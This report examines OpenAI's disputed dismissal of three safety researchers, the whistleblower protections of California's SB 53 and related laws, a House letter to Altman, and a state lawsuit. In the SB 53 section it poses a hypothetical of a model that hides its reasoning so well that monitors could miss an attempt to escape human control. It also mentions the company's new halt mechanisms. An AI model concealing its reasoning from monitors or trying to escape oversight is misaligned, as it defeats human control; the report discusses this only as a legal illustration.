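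The evidence does not fully support Koch's description of the episode as OpenAI promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR and has not said what the three shared. Regardless of who is right about the dismissals, they could weaken outside audits. Altman said on 12 September that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea, but evaluators also need employees who will answer their questions frankly. An employee who fears being fired for answering too fully will probably refer every question to a lawyer. The researchers worried that OpenAI might use their case to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

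OpenAI could reduce the problem by agreeing on written rules with each evaluator before an audit begins. The rules would state which systems the evaluator may ask about, who can approve an exception and how quickly they must decide. Staff would know when they could speak safely, and the company could enforce the rules without seeming to punish people for being candid.

### What is established, alleged and unknown

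- Established: OpenAI dismissed the three and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It had invited METR to investigate the break-in. It has published no evidence against the three and has not disclosed its specific reasons.
- Alleged by OpenAI or in press reports: The three passed details of internal model designs to Greenblatt, in some cases through disappearing messages, and committed several violations between them.
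- Alleged by the researchers: OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and had no good grounds for any of them. Colleagues became afraid to speak as a result.
- Unknown: What information changed hands, if any, whether OpenAI had approved its release, who was the source for the article about Astra, and whether OpenAI has overlooked similar conduct by staff who were less critical.

How OpenAI chose whom to investigate may matter most. If many of its researchers chat with friends at safety groups on Signal, and the company looked only at the phones of those who had campaigned for more monitoring, that choice could be retaliation even if the violations were real. Free Press Journal, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the three had campaigned inside the company to keep the workings of AI visible and open to outside scrutiny. OpenAI could address the suspicion by disclosing how many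 people it investigated and how it chose them.

In two earlier cases, OpenAI and a critic it had dismissed also gave incompatible reasons for the dismissal. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and, in January 2026, the safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. It said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders can't tell which side is right in either case. Companies dismiss safety staff for ordinary reasons too, so a few disputed cases over more than two years do not prove a practice of retaliation. But an employee deciding whether to speak up will probably notice them.

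### Whether the law would protect the three researchers

If OpenAI's account is right, SB 53 almost certainly does not protect Korbak, Balesni or Wang. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees because their work involved assessing serious risks, and Wang may qualify because the definition includes people who manage such risks. But the law protects only reports made to officials or inside the company, and Greenblatt was a private researcher.

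The researchers' own account would not be enough either, though this is less obvious. They say they were doing their jobs and shared nothing improper. Dismissing someone for doing her job well is unfair, but in an at-will state it is usually legal. To win under SB 53, the researchers would have to show that OpenAI dismissed them at least partly because of a protected report. A conversation with METR is not a protected report because METR is not a permitted recipient under the law, even though OpenAI had invited it in.

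The most promising route would be a complaint that a staff member had made inside the company. Suppose a safety researcher tells her manager that a new model hides its reasoning so well that monitors could miss an attempt to escape human control. Her complaint is protected if she has reasonable cause to think this creates a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths. A complaint that the company is ignoring monitoring promises in its published safety framework is also protected. Suppose the company fires her a month later, citing her use of disappearing messages. If she shows that her complaint contributed to the decision, the company would need clear proof that it would have fired her for the messages alone.

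In her case, evidence of how the company treated other employees could be decisive. The company would struggle to meet that standard if ten colleagues had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, but probably not if it had dismissed all ten.

The three have said publicly that they cared about monitoring, and Balesni clearly thinks he lost his job because of his views. They have not publicly identified an internal report that meets SB 53's conditions. A general campaign for more readable models might not be specific enough to qualify.

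Other laws would help only at the edges:

- California's older whistleblower law would protect an internal report of a suspected breach of SB 53, but not the alleged messages to Greenblatt.
- Section 980 of the state's Labor Code restricts employers from asking to see workers' personal accounts and messages. It makes an exception for material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and OpenAI would surely rely on it. The researchers could still argue that the company asked to see more than it needed.
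- Former employees in California can ask for copies of their personnel records. That might show what reasons OpenAI wrote down, though an investigation file may contain material it could withhold.
- Federal labour law protects workers who act together over their working conditions. The risks of a product to the public are not usually a working condition, and the protection does not extend to supervisors.

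If Congress had passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, internal complaints would have qualified for legal protection more easily, but messages to a private researcher would still have been unprotected.

If OpenAI had fully adopted the letter's second principle, it would have had to name an independent expert organization that staff could contact about risks. METR would have been an obvious choice. The company could still have dismissed someone for sharing unrelated secrets, but an employee who told METR about a danger could have relied on a written promise.

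### The House letter and its aftermath

Soon after the news broke, Casar wrote on X that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency, Nolan reported. The letter he led on 29 October was worded slightly more carefully, describing the three as "apparent whistleblowers". In it, the twenty Democrats asked Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November.

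They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to describe trade secrets in a public reply, but it could brief members of Congress in confidence. Secrecy would be a weaker reason not to answer the question about other dismissals, since the company could give a number without naming anyone. But an answer of "none" would be of limited use, because OpenAI maintains that it fired these three for reasons other than raising safety concerns.

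The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. If the promise covered sharing information with outside safety groups, it would go further than SB 53 or the federal bill and come close to what the Right to Warn signatories asked for in 2024. OpenAI would have to decide how to treat an employee who shares a real safety concern and a trade secret in the same message, which is much the same problem the signatories left unresolved.

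OpenAI is not publicly known to have replied as of early December 2026, and it did not have to. It had taken three weeks to answer Casar's August letter.

The lawmakers had also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of those models from 20 September to 1 October. If the lawmakers meant this pause, it had ended four weeks before they wrote, which shows how much members of Congress depended on the company for basic facts.

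OpenAI has changed how it tests models since the break-in. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. These changes address roughly what the two employees reportedly complained about, but they do not give employees a better way to get future warnings past an executive who is worried about a launch date.

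Those earlier warnings may be tested most directly in court. California's attorney general, who had already subpoenaed OpenAI, sued the company on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards and that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. Two employees' warnings to executives, months before the attack, that the company was not monitoring its models properly would be important evidence on whether it was foreseeable. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the state could demand the warnings and the executives' replies, which Congress had only been able to request.
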